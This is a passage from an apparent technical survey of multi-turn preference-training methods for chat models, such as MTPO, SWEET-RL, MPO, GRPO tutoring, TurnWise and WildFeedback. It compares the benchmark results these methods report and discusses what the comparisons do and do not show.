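This is a mirror-descent step, with η as the step size. Replies that tend to win become more likely, and the first two factors keep the policy near the reference model and its previous version. For example, if two replies are equally likely under both models and have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, then with η = 5 the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second.

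Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the unique equilibrium. After t rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 32 · H · M² / ( β² · (t + 1) ), where H is the number of turns and M, which is at least 1, bounds the size of the Q-values. This bound is informative only after many rounds. With ten turns and β = 0.01, the largest penalty in their final settings, it is still about 64 after 50,000 rounds, even with M = 1, while a policy that starts as the reference model is at most 50 away before any training.

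A variant called MTPO-τ uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference model for self-play. Shani and colleagues think it does better in practice because the mixture is more random, so the two conversations in a comparison differ more.

They also derive multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It replaces the win probability in the Q-value with a reward model's score for the finished conversation, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

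MTPO and multi-turn RLHF can learn different behavior when the user is unpredictable. In the earlier example of asking a question or answering at once, the rater preferred asking 54.1% of the time, although asking scored lower on average. MTPO therefore learns to ask, as M-DPO does, but for MTPO this isn't an error because its stated goal is to win comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF learns to answer at once. Its reward model takes the user's response as input, so it can score successful and failed questions separately, and training then averages those scores.

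### What the practical version needs

The theory assumes exact Q-values for every history, which nobody can compute for a language model. In practice, Shani and colleagues train a second network, called the critic, to predict from a history how the conversation will turn out. For every prompt, the current policy generates two conversations with a simulated user, and a preference model estimates which one is better. Training makes a reply more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted. The critic makes one prediction per turn, not per token, which matches the theory's treatment of a whole reply as one action.

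The practical version leaves out the term that keeps each new policy near the previous one, to simplify the method and save computation. It is closer to ordinary policy-gradient training with a KL penalty than to the algorithm in the proof.

### Education Dialogue

Shani and colleagues built a test environment in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the Cold War, to a student. Each student has a favourite way of learning, which the teacher doesn't know in advance, and some get anxious or rude if taught another way. In one sample conversation, the student finds the Solar System boring and asks for something hands-on, so the teacher suggests building a scale model out of balls.

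Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, and smaller T5 models were trained on them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini also supplied the preferences. Its instructions were to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching that encourages questions and to ignore whether the student understood the topic, so the labels measure the style of the lesson more than its success.

The single-turn baselines used two kinds of preference label. For the first, Gemini saw two possible replies at one turn and judged which would lead to a better interaction. For the second, a look-ahead label, the conversation continued to its end from each reply before Gemini compared the results. Each kind of label was used to train one model with RLHF and one with Nash-MD, a single-turn method that is also designed to find a Nash equilibrium. DPO and KTO were not among the baselines.

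The table gives the percentage of 1,000 comparisons that the first method won, with Gemini Ultra as the judge. Single-turn RLHF here means the version trained on rated replies.

| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against imitation only | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
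| Single-turn RLHF against imitation only | 79.4 | 70.5 |

These margins are far larger than chance would produce. Their growth with model size is harder to interpret. There are only two sizes, and single-turn RLHF did worse against the imitation model at the larger one, so part of MTPO-τ's bigger lead there may come from a weaker baseline. MTPO-τ also had one more setting to tune, the mixing rate, for which Shani and colleagues tried four values.

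At 770M parameters, switching from single-turn to multi-turn feedback within RLHF helped only slightly. Replacing the reward model with direct preferences helped much more. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, which Shani and colleagues defend by saying that agreement with Gemini was the aim. The result shows that MTPO-τ learns a given judge's preferences well, but no people rated the lessons.

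A wider comparison at 770M parameters used Flan-T5 XL as the judge and repeated the training three times. MTPO-τ beat the RLHF model trained with rated replies in 64.6% of comparisons and the RLHF model trained with look-ahead labels in 63.4%. The two RLHF models were about even, with the look-ahead version winning 48.5% of comparisons between them. The two Nash-MD models were also about even.

Shani and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that look-ahead labels clearly improve DPO. But the raters in Education Dialogue already had instructions to consider the effect on the rest of the conversation, which may be easy to guess when the student complains openly. Shani and colleagues also point out that look-ahead values go out of date as the policy changes, so their result is a reason for caution about fixed labels more than about look-ahead in general.

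### Car Dealer

In the second environment, a 770-million-parameter model sells a car to a simulated customer, and the reward is the sale price. Shani and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry rule to turn prices into preferences, so the preferences here did come from a hidden reward.

In Car Dealer, when the algorithms could query the true reward or preference during training, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average reward of 58.4 and MTPO reached 57.1, so MTPO lost little by using only preferences. When the algorithms first had to learn a reward or preference model from recorded comparisons, multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2 and MTPO reached 58.6. The averages come from five runs, with margins of about 0.3. The experiment had no single-turn baseline, so the results don't show whether multi-turn training itself helps.

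### A critic that knows the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with multi-turn DPO. Its benchmark, ColBench, has two tasks in which a model works with a simulated user for up to ten rounds. In the first, the model writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from an incomplete description and can ask about the missing details. In the second, it designs a web page, and the user describes how each draft differs from the intended page. Only the simulated user can see the target code or page.

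Multi-turn DPO and SWEET-RL started from the same recorded conversations, 15,000 for programming and 6,000 for web design, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the assistant before either method was applied to it. Multi-turn DPO trained the model directly on pairs of these conversations, preferring the one with the higher score. SWEET-RL trained a critic first and then the policy.

1. A critic learns to score each reply. It sees the reference solution, and training raises the total score of the preferred conversation above that of the rejected one.
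2. At each turn of the recorded conversations, the policy writes 16 candidate replies. The critic ranks them, and one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a pair.
3. The ordinary DPO loss trains the policy on these pairs, without showing it the reference solution.

SWEET-RL is an alternative to multi-turn DPO that Zhou and colleagues built almost entirely from DPO's components. For the programming task, the critic scores a reply by the average log-ratio of the reply's tokens, so its training loss is M-DPO's loss with two changes, the averaging and the extra information. The policy is trained with single-turn DPO on new labels.

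Giving the critic the reference solution should also reduce the effect of luck. The simulated user bases its answers on the reference code, so a critic with access to that code can largely predict them, while they remain uncertain for the policy.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Functions passing all tests (%) | Web pages closer to the target than GPT-4o's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2 | 38.6 |
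| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2 | — |

Multi-turn DPO achieved two thirds of SWEET-RL's gain in programming. The six-point difference between the two methods has a standard error of about 2.2 points, given 1,000 test tasks. The 5.4-point difference in web design is less certain because that test has only 500 tasks.

Without the reference solution (last row), SWEET-RL did no better than multi-turn DPO and probably somewhat worse. Its lead therefore depends on information that multi-turn DPO couldn't use and that most ordinary chats don't have. The version without the reference solution still had fresh replies, but they didn't make up for the loss.

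The critic also needs enough data. With 3,000 training conversations, multi-turn DPO did better than SWEET-RL, which overtook it only with more. In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the smaller model's conversations. The success rate rose from 35.0% to 41.8% with multi-turn DPO and to 45.6% with SWEET-RL, but the difference between the two methods was less than two standard errors. Multi-turn DPO can evidently learn from a weaker model's conversations, whereas imitating the successful conversations lowered the success rate to 31.9%.

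### Preferences at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, treat a conversation as a game with a verdict at every turn. Each of two players tries to win as many turns as possible. Their first method, MPO (Multi-step Preference Optimization), trains the policy on the loss

( log-ratio − β · [ Q − (turns left, including this one) / 2 ] )²

Here Q is the expected number of turns the player will win from this reply onwards, and β is a step size. The log-ratio compares the policy with its version from the previous round. With one turn left, the loss is the same as SPPO's, and half the number of turns serves as the constant that replaced log Z(x).

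In the main experiment, Wu, Viano and colleagues estimated Q only from the probability of winning the current turn. In that form, MPO is SPPO applied at every turn. They also tried including the rest of the conversation in the estimate, which helped slightly in the first two rounds but led to a similar final win rate.

The second method, OMPO, is an optimistic version of MPO that extrapolates from the last two rounds of preferences. In theory, it needs a number of updates proportional to H / ε to come within ε of the equilibrium, compared with H⁴ / ε² for MPO. On small grid-world problems with exact values, OMPO got very close to the equilibrium in 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000.

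The language-model test used Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained for three rounds on labels from a small pairwise preference model called PairRM. GPT-4o mini gave each turn a rating from 1 to 10 on the conversations in MT-Bench-101, a benchmark with thirteen categories. All the methods, including the DPO versions, used fresh replies from the current policy. Iterative DPO sampled five complete conversations per prompt and paired the best with the worst, while Step-DPO formed a pair at every turn. The table gives each method's best score over the rounds.

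| Loss | Labels for complete conversations | Labels at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.36 | 6.55 (Step-DPO) |
| SPPO | 6.58 | 6.74 (MPO) |

The untrained model scored 6.22 and OMPO 6.78. Labels at every turn added 0.16 to 0.19 points, and SPPO's loss added 0.18 to 0.22. The two changes seem to be independent, and each accounts for about half of MPO's lead over iterative DPO. These differences are small on a ten-point scale, and the scores have no error margins. Iterative DPO was unstable, dropping to 5.39 in the third round.

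Labels at every turn did better on MT-Bench-101, and verdicts on complete conversations did better in Education Dialogue, probably because the two tests reward different things. MT-Bench-101 scores each turn separately and averages the results, so a reply that helps only later in the conversation adds little to the score. In Education Dialogue, a teacher who finds out how the student likes to learn can use that knowledge for the rest of the lesson. Labels at every turn also give more feedback per conversation.

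The methods scored similarly on mathematics, where reasoning steps took the place of turns. Starting from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, OMPO answered 87.8% of GSM8K problems and 57.9% of MATH problems correctly. Step-DPO with the same preference model reached 87.5% and 56.2%, and a version that used GPT-4 to locate the first mistake reached 86.8% and 58.4%.

### GRPO and PPO in dialogue

GRPO needs no critic, which makes it a natural choice for training on complete conversations. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B as a mathematics tutor. For each of 10,000 problems, the tutor held eight dialogues with a student simulated by Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was the share of the student's answers after the dialogue that were correct, minus a penalty λ if a judge found the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful.

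The comparison is with MDPO, a multi-turn version of DPO that masks the student's messages. The gain in the table is the rise in the student's success rate on 500 new problems, in percentage points. A reward model not used in training rated the teaching quality.

| Tutor | Gain in solved problems | Dialogues that leaked the solution (%) | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
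| MDPO | 16.4 | 35.6 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| GRPO, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |

MDPO helped students solve more problems, but it leaked more solutions than the untrained model. GRPO with a penalty for leaks did better on every measure. The independent teaching score is more convincing evidence of this than the leak test, which used the same instructions as the training reward, though with a different judge. Without the penalty, GRPO produced a tutor that usually gave the answer away (last row).

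Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe DPO-based methods as training on static data from an older version of the model, while their tutor learnt from new dialogues throughout training. The margin therefore reflects differences in both the algorithm and the data. Wang and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with offline DPO had the same problem.

Much of the dialogue work from 2026 builds on GRPO or PPO and focuses on how to divide credit between turns. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that clarifies ambiguous references. It samples four complete conversations for each training episode and applies the same advantage to every reply in a conversation, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. M-DPO has the same weakness because it also applies a single preference judgment to all the replies.

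PPO can treat the turns differently because its critic estimates how good each conversation history is. *ATPO* (2026), a study of medical dialogues with up to eight turns, includes a PPO baseline that estimates one value per turn, much as MTPO does. *SocialRL* (2026) argues that GRPO becomes noisier than PPO over long conversations because GRPO subtracts the same group average at every point in the conversation. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) also finds that a short-horizon bias limits ordinary GRPO in long dialogues. These comparisons help in choosing among reinforcement-learning methods, but not in choosing between those methods and an extension of DPO or KTO.

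Luck can also distort GRPO's training, even with numerical rewards. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. In the earlier example of asking or answering, a group of four might contain three conversations in which the model answers at once and earns 6. If it asks a question in the fourth and earns 10, that conversation's advantage is +1.73. If it asks and earns nothing, the advantage is −1.73. Earning 10 is more common than earning nothing, so training favours asking. Without the division, the two advantages would be +3 and −4.5, which correctly favours answering. With groups of four, the division makes training favour the wrong reply in this example however often the policy currently asks. Larger groups reduce the problem as long as both replies are common in them.

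PPO can also improve the simulated user. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it to train simulated patients, students and chat partners. A judge scored each message for consistency, for example with the assigned persona, and they report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. Any method that learns from simulated conversations, including online versions of DPO, could use simulated users trained this way.

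### Stability in control tasks

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop study, compares GRPO, DPO and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which, like DPO, learns from preferred and rejected examples. The two tasks, a grid world and a racing game in which the model shares control, don't involve dialogue.

According to the paper's abstract, DPO and CPO can make a policy worse if the rejected examples aren't valid negatives. They also have trouble recovering several different ways of behaving from the starting model. This might happen when there are two good routes around an obstacle and a preference pair marks one as rejected, which teaches the policy to avoid a good route. Dialogue may have the same problem, because two very different conversations can be equally helpful. GRPO would give both the same reward. However, GRPO wasn't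 stable in every setting either, and adding a term for imitating demonstrations made it more robust in some.

### Cost

M-DPO keeps two language models in memory, the policy and the frozen reference model, and can train on existing conversations. MTPO adds a critic, a preference model and a simulated user. It trains the critic along with the policy, so a critic of the same size roughly doubles the number of parameters to update. Shani and colleagues used 16 specialised processors, which ran about 0.1 training steps per second. At that rate, the 50,000 steps took nearly six days for models of at most 3 billion parameters.

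GRPO trains without a critic but needs several conversations per prompt. One pass over the tutoring problems takes 80,000 dialogues of up to 16 messages, plus the judges' verdicts and sampled answers from the student. *When to Ask, When to Answer* uses about 44,000 conversations for its single pass.

SWEET-RL needs no new user messages. Its extra computation goes into the critic and the 16 candidate replies per turn, and critic training can finish before policy training begins. MPO and OMPO have no critic and can use a small preference model, but they need several replies at every turn in every round.

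A critic is also hard to train well. When Zhou and colleagues gave theirs a conventional output layer that predicts a number, programming success fell from 40.4% to 36.2%, only slightly above multi-turn DPO. When they stopped dividing its scores by reply length, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies and success fell to 3.6%. A team with recorded conversations and no reference solutions would probably do better to start with multi-turn DPO. Where a good simulated user and a reliable reward are available, the tutoring results suggest that online GRPO is worth the extra conversations.

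### The comparisons side by side

The last column shows whether the baseline also trained on new output from the current policy. The table omits REFUEL, DMPO and SDPO because they are extensions themselves. REFUEL led the best DPO version by 2.9 points.

| Method and task | Baseline | Model and data | Judge or measure | Result (method / baseline) | Same fresh data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ, Education Dialogue | single-turn RLHF on rated replies | T5, 770M and 3B; new conversations | Gemini Ultra | wins 72.3% and 95.1% | no extension tested |
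| MTPO-τ, Education Dialogue | multi-turn RLHF | the same | Gemini Ultra | wins 71.2% and 86.1% | no extension tested |
| MTPO, Car Dealer | multi-turn RLHF | T5, 770M; new conversations | sale price | 58.6 / 53.2 | no extension tested |
| SWEET-RL, programming | DPO on recorded pairs of conversations | Llama 8B; 15,000 conversations | hidden tests | 40.4% / 34.4% | no |
| SWEET-RL, programming | the same | Llama 70B; the same conversations | hidden tests | 45.6% / 41.8% | no |
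| SWEET-RL, web design | the same | Llama 8B; 6,000 conversations | similarity to the target page, against GPT-4o | 48.2% / 42.8% | no |
| OMPO, MT-Bench-101 | iterative DPO on the best and worst of five conversations | Mistral 7B; three rounds | GPT-4o mini, 1–10 | 6.78 / 6.36 | yes, with fewer labels |
| OMPO, MT-Bench-101 | DPO on pairs at every turn | the same | GPT-4o mini, 1–10 | 6.78 / 6.55 | yes |
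| GRPO (λ = 0.75), tutoring | DPO with the student's messages masked | Qwen 7B; 10,000 problems, eight dialogues each for GRPO | gain in solved problems | 25.3 / 16.4 points | no |
| GRPO, control tasks | DPO and CPO | grid world and racing | stability | DPO and CPO degrade without valid negatives | not stated in the abstract |

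## What do general chat models gain from multi-turn preference data?

Researchers have tested most extensions and dedicated methods on one task at a time, such as tutoring, negotiation or coding. A general chat assistant has to handle all of these, and developers who publish their training recipes mostly use plain DPO on single exchanges. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) added multi-turn conversations to one such recipe without changing the loss. Scores for the model's replies late in a conversation rose by several points and its single-turn scores hardly changed, although extra single exchanges produced part of the same gain.

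### Preference data in open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training steps for its Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models. According to Graf and colleagues, both recipes use mainly single-turn data. When such recipes include multi-turn conversations, their developers haven't systematically checked what the conversations contribute.

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, also consists of single exchanges. Its prompts come from instruction datasets, and GPT-4 rates four models' replies to each one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists Tulu 3 and an earlier chat model, Zephyr, among the models trained on it. Developers have had an alternative since at least 2022, when Anthropic drew its preference data from conversations. Cost is probably one reason they still use single exchanges. Graf and colleagues point out that collecting conversations from people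 is expensive and that realistic simulated users are hard to build.

### Early doubts about preference training

By 2023, some evidence suggested that preference training helped less in long interactions than in short ones. *MINT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) tested 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, coding and household tasks. A model could run Python code and propose two solutions. If the first was wrong, a simulated user said so but gave no other feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 2 models solved within one turn and within five. The chat versions were trained with RLHF.

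| Llama 2 | Base model, one turn | Chat version, one turn | Base model, five turns | Chat version, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| 13B | 0.2 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| 70B | 1.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | 17.9 |

Llama 2's chat versions did slightly better than the base models with one turn and worse with five. Only the largest model's difference of 8.5 points is clearly bigger than chance would produce with 586 problems. That difference was similar, at 8.7 points, when GPT-4 gave the models advice after each attempt. But the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the chat versions also went through supervised training.

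Multi-turn training data gave mixed results in the same test. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate ChatGPT's side of users' conversations. The 7B version solved 12.6% of the problems, more than its base model, but the 13B version solved only 8.4%, far fewer than its base model. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect faults in the training data.

In *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared three chat models before and after preference training. On a ten-point scale, InternLM2-Chat rose from 6.69 to 6.85 at 7B and from 6.95 to 7.05 at 20B, while Mistral-7B fell from 6.95 to 6.89. They suggest that preference training had so little effect because developers collected the data mainly from single exchanges. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on multi-turn preferences.

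Their benchmark also supplies the earlier replies, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked, so the model being tested writes only the next one. In a side experiment on two of the thirteen tasks, Bai, Liu and colleagues had ChatGLM3-6B continue from its own replies instead. Its scores then fell from turn to turn, whereas they rose with the supplied replies. The good replies evidently gave the model something to copy, so a test of this kind can hide mistakes that would accumulate with a real user.

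### The same question with and without a history

Neither benchmark shows whether a low score comes from the conversation or from the difficulty of the question. TurnWise separates the two by testing models on each question twice.

1. The last message of each conversation is an instruction from AlpacaEval, for example to describe the winning play of a championship game as a sports commentator would.
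2. A language model writes up to seven earlier user messages on related subjects, such as a question about memorable plays in sports history. Every message makes sense on its own.
3. GPT-4 answers the earlier messages.
4. The model being tested reads this history and answers the last message.
5. GPT-4.1 compares the answer with one that was written without any history.

The absolute score is a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's answers. It can be compared directly with the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score, which uses the same instructions and competing answers. In the self-comparison, the competing answers are the model's own, written without a history. A score below 50% means that the judge prefers those answers.

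Nine of the ten released models scored below 50% in the self-comparison. Only Qwen 3 8B gained from the history, scoring 53.2% against itself. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, and its absolute score was 83.5%, compared with 88.5% on AlpacaEval.

The two measures sometimes disagree. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with a history than without one on the absolute score (18.7% against 16.3%), yet won only 40.2% of comparisons with itself. One possible reason is that the self-comparison doesn't correct for length, so a model that writes shorter replies later in a conversation could lose to its own longer ones without being less helpful.

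### Adding conversations to Olmo 3's data

To make training conversations, Graf and colleagues took prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4.1 write one to seven earlier user messages for each. Some paraphrase the prompt, as if the user had been dissatisfied and tried again. Others ask related questions, as if the user were exploring a subject. GPT-4.1 writes each message from the original prompt alone, so it doesn't have to simulate a user responding to the model's replies. The original prompt comes last, so developers can keep an existing preference pair and put a history in front of it.

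They also made conversations by self-talk, in which a language model plays the user as well. The simulated user changes earlier instructions, asks for clarification or builds on something the assistant has said.

Each pair took its preferred reply from a strong model and its rejected reply from a weak one, so no judge was needed to label them. The strong and weak models were either GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 32-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Graf and colleagues added these pairs to Olmo 3's preference data and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and the recipe's usual settings. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge.

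| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Absolute score | AlpacaEval | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| DPO, single-turn data | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, with 10,000 stacked conversations | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, with 10,000 stacked and self-talk conversations | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
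| DPO, with 20,000 stacked and self-talk conversations | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Single-turn DPO produced most of the rise in the absolute score, from 10.0 to 37.4. Preference training on single exchanges can evidently make replies late in a conversation much better, which MINT and MT-Bench-101 gave little reason to expect. Single-turn DPO raised the self-comparison by only 4.9 points. Adding 20,000 multi-turn conversations raised it by another 9.2 points and the absolute score by 6.0.

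If TurnWise uses all 805 AlpacaEval instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both gains are probably too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. A second training run might still give somewhat different figures, and Graf and colleagues evaluated each model only once.

The headline 12% improvement comes from supervised training instead. When Graf and colleagues trained the model to imitate the strong models' replies in 10,000 stacked conversations, the self-comparison rose from 30.1 to 42.9, but IFEval fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4. They suspect that imitation depends more on the absolute quality of the replies, while DPO needs only a difference between two replies. They therefore recommend adding the conversations at the preference stage or using a very strong model to write the replies.

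### Is it the extra turns that help?

The new conversations add chat data as well as turns. To separate these effects, Graf and colleagues cut the 10,000 mixed conversations to shorter lengths and repeated the training with DPO.

| Maximum length of the added conversations | Absolute score | AlpacaEval | Self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversations added | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| One turn | 38.6 | 50.1 | 38.9 |
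| Two turns | 38.1 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| Four turns | 39.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| Eight turns | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 |

Training on single exchanges alone raised the self-comparison score to 38.9, about two thirds of the gain from the full conversations, and matched the full conversations on the absolute score. The gap between the absolute score and AlpacaEval is much smaller with the full conversations, but only because the AlpacaEval score is lower. So with 10,000 conversations, the only evidence that the additional turns matter is a 2 to 4 point advantage in the self-comparison, which is close to what chance could produce.

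There is no such control for the 20,000 conversations, which had the largest effect. In the supervised version of the test, which didn't use DPO, the full conversations reached an absolute score of 20.7 and the single exchanges 16.9, so the turns seem to have contributed more there.

The test is also a weak measure of some abilities that matter in conversation. Every message makes sense on its own, so a model never has to combine information from several turns or ask what the user means. Only the last reply is scored, and it follows a history that GPT-4 wrote, so the test excludes covariate shift. When Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best DPO model's self-comparison score fell only from 44.2 to 42.7, and the differences between the training mixtures stayed much the same. This is reassuring about imperfect histories in general, but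 GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes may differ from Olmo's own.

### When the user reveals the task in pieces

Losses are far larger when a model needs information from several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 complete instructions into small pieces. In one instruction, a boy is making snowballs, and the user first asks only how long he will need to get ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, and the conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

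Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

The models' reliability fell more than their capability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score in a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a complete solution too early and then stick to it.

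Another of their experiments suggests how much a model's own history can hurt its performance. At the end of a conversation, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received that list without any previous conversation. The last message contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation apparently lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by about 18 points. TurnWise can't detect this kind of loss because it doesn't let a model build on its own mistakes.

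Laban and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show that this training causes the early guesses. The pattern fits Zhang, Knox and Choi's conjecture that raters favour complete but presumptuous answers over questions, but it also fits other explanations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, not a loss of ability. They report a method that significantly reduced the drop in performance in several models.

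If they are right, training on histories with self-contained questions, as in TurnWise, would not address the main problem. Look-ahead labels seem better for this because they can reward a model for waiting or asking. *CollabLLM*'s tests support this for one small model, but the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of task, so it is unclear whether a general assistant would benefit as much.

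### Follow-ups from real users

Chat assistant users often show in their next message what was wrong with the assistant's reply. That message can serve as a look-ahead label without a simulated user. But it covers only the reply the user saw, and DPO needs a second reply to the same history.

Shi, Wang and colleagues construct the missing reply as follows.

1. GPT-4 searches conversations between users and ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using eighteen criteria such as thanks, requests for revision and complaints about factual errors.
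2. When a user is dissatisfied, everything before the criticised reply becomes the history, and the criticised reply becomes the rejected one.
3. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for instance a short and direct answer.
4. GPT-4 writes a new reply with this summary as an instruction, and that becomes the preferred reply.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being trained writes both replies and sees the summary for only one of them. In both versions, the user never saw the preferred reply, so the label depends on GPT-4's reading of the complaint. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human annotators about which messages expressed dissatisfaction, though about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

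Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs, first to imitate the preferred replies and then with DPO. They did the same with UltraFeedback's prompts and newly written replies. Each table cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 / 15.4 | 22.9 / 20.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
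| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's replies | 32.5 / 30.5 | 32.2 / 32.6 | 40.6 / 27.6 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4's replies | 34.9 / 32.4 | 34.2 / 32.9 | 39.4 / 27.9 |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own replies | 27.2 / 28.7 | 28.8 / 20.2 | 38.3 / 29.2 |
| WildFeedback, the model's own replies | 29.0 / 30.1 | 30.1 / 22.1 | 42.6 / 36.1 |

WildFeedback did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Its average lead was about 2 points, while UltraFeedback by itself added about 8 points to the untrained models. Both tests use single prompts, so they are a weak measure of what a model learnt from long histories.

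In 540 test cases drawn from users' own conversations, GPT-4 preferred the WildFeedback version of Llama 3 in 45.5% of cases and the UltraFeedback version in 38.8%. The gap was larger when GPT-4 received the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. Using the checklist favours a model trained on similar summaries, though it may also bring GPT-4's judgments closer to what users want.

Other researchers have had less success with users' feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether models improve when trained on what users say in their feedback, not just on whether it is positive or negative. Using the content of the feedback helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench.

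### How much do the users' words contribute?

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran controls that help show what general chat models gain from multi-turn preference data. They classified the messages in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% were renewed attempts at a request with feedback, while 1.25% were praise. The first category includes any clarification or refinement of a request, so it covers more than dissatisfaction.

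In the first method, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites its reply using the user's follow-up, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the control, the model writes a new reply without access to the follow-up or the original reply. The second method also works when the user never responded. The model writes 64 replies to a message, a reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and the best and worst replies form a preference pair. In the control, the reward model ranks the replies without the summary.

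The first column of results comes from conversations with 100 users whose data the researchers kept out of training. OpenAI's o3 compared each reply with ChatGPT's original reply, judging as the user in that conversation might.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate in users' conversations (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 |
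| Rewrites with the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3 | 77.9 |

In real conversations, training on users' prompts without the follow-ups achieved about 70% of the first method's gain. The follow-ups added 5.7 points, and the summaries of past preferences added 3.4. Neither made much difference on AlpacaEval, which makes sense because a single prompt from a stranger gives a model no chance to use what it has learnt about adapting to a user.

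Filtering mattered more than the follow-ups. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model rated below the original reply, and removed low-quality examples. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points in users' conversations with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. Some users give harmful or contradictory feedback, or criticise a reply for missing something they hadn't asked for. The filter removes such cases, but a user's complaint then affects training only if the reward model rates the rewrite at least as high as the original reply.

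The follow-ups weren't always responses to the replies in the training data, either. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and used Llama to generate new assistant replies between them. Llama was given the surrounding conversation, which should have reduced the mismatch, but a user's complaint was still about ChatGPT's original reply. A company that trained on its own assistant's conversations wouldn't have this problem.

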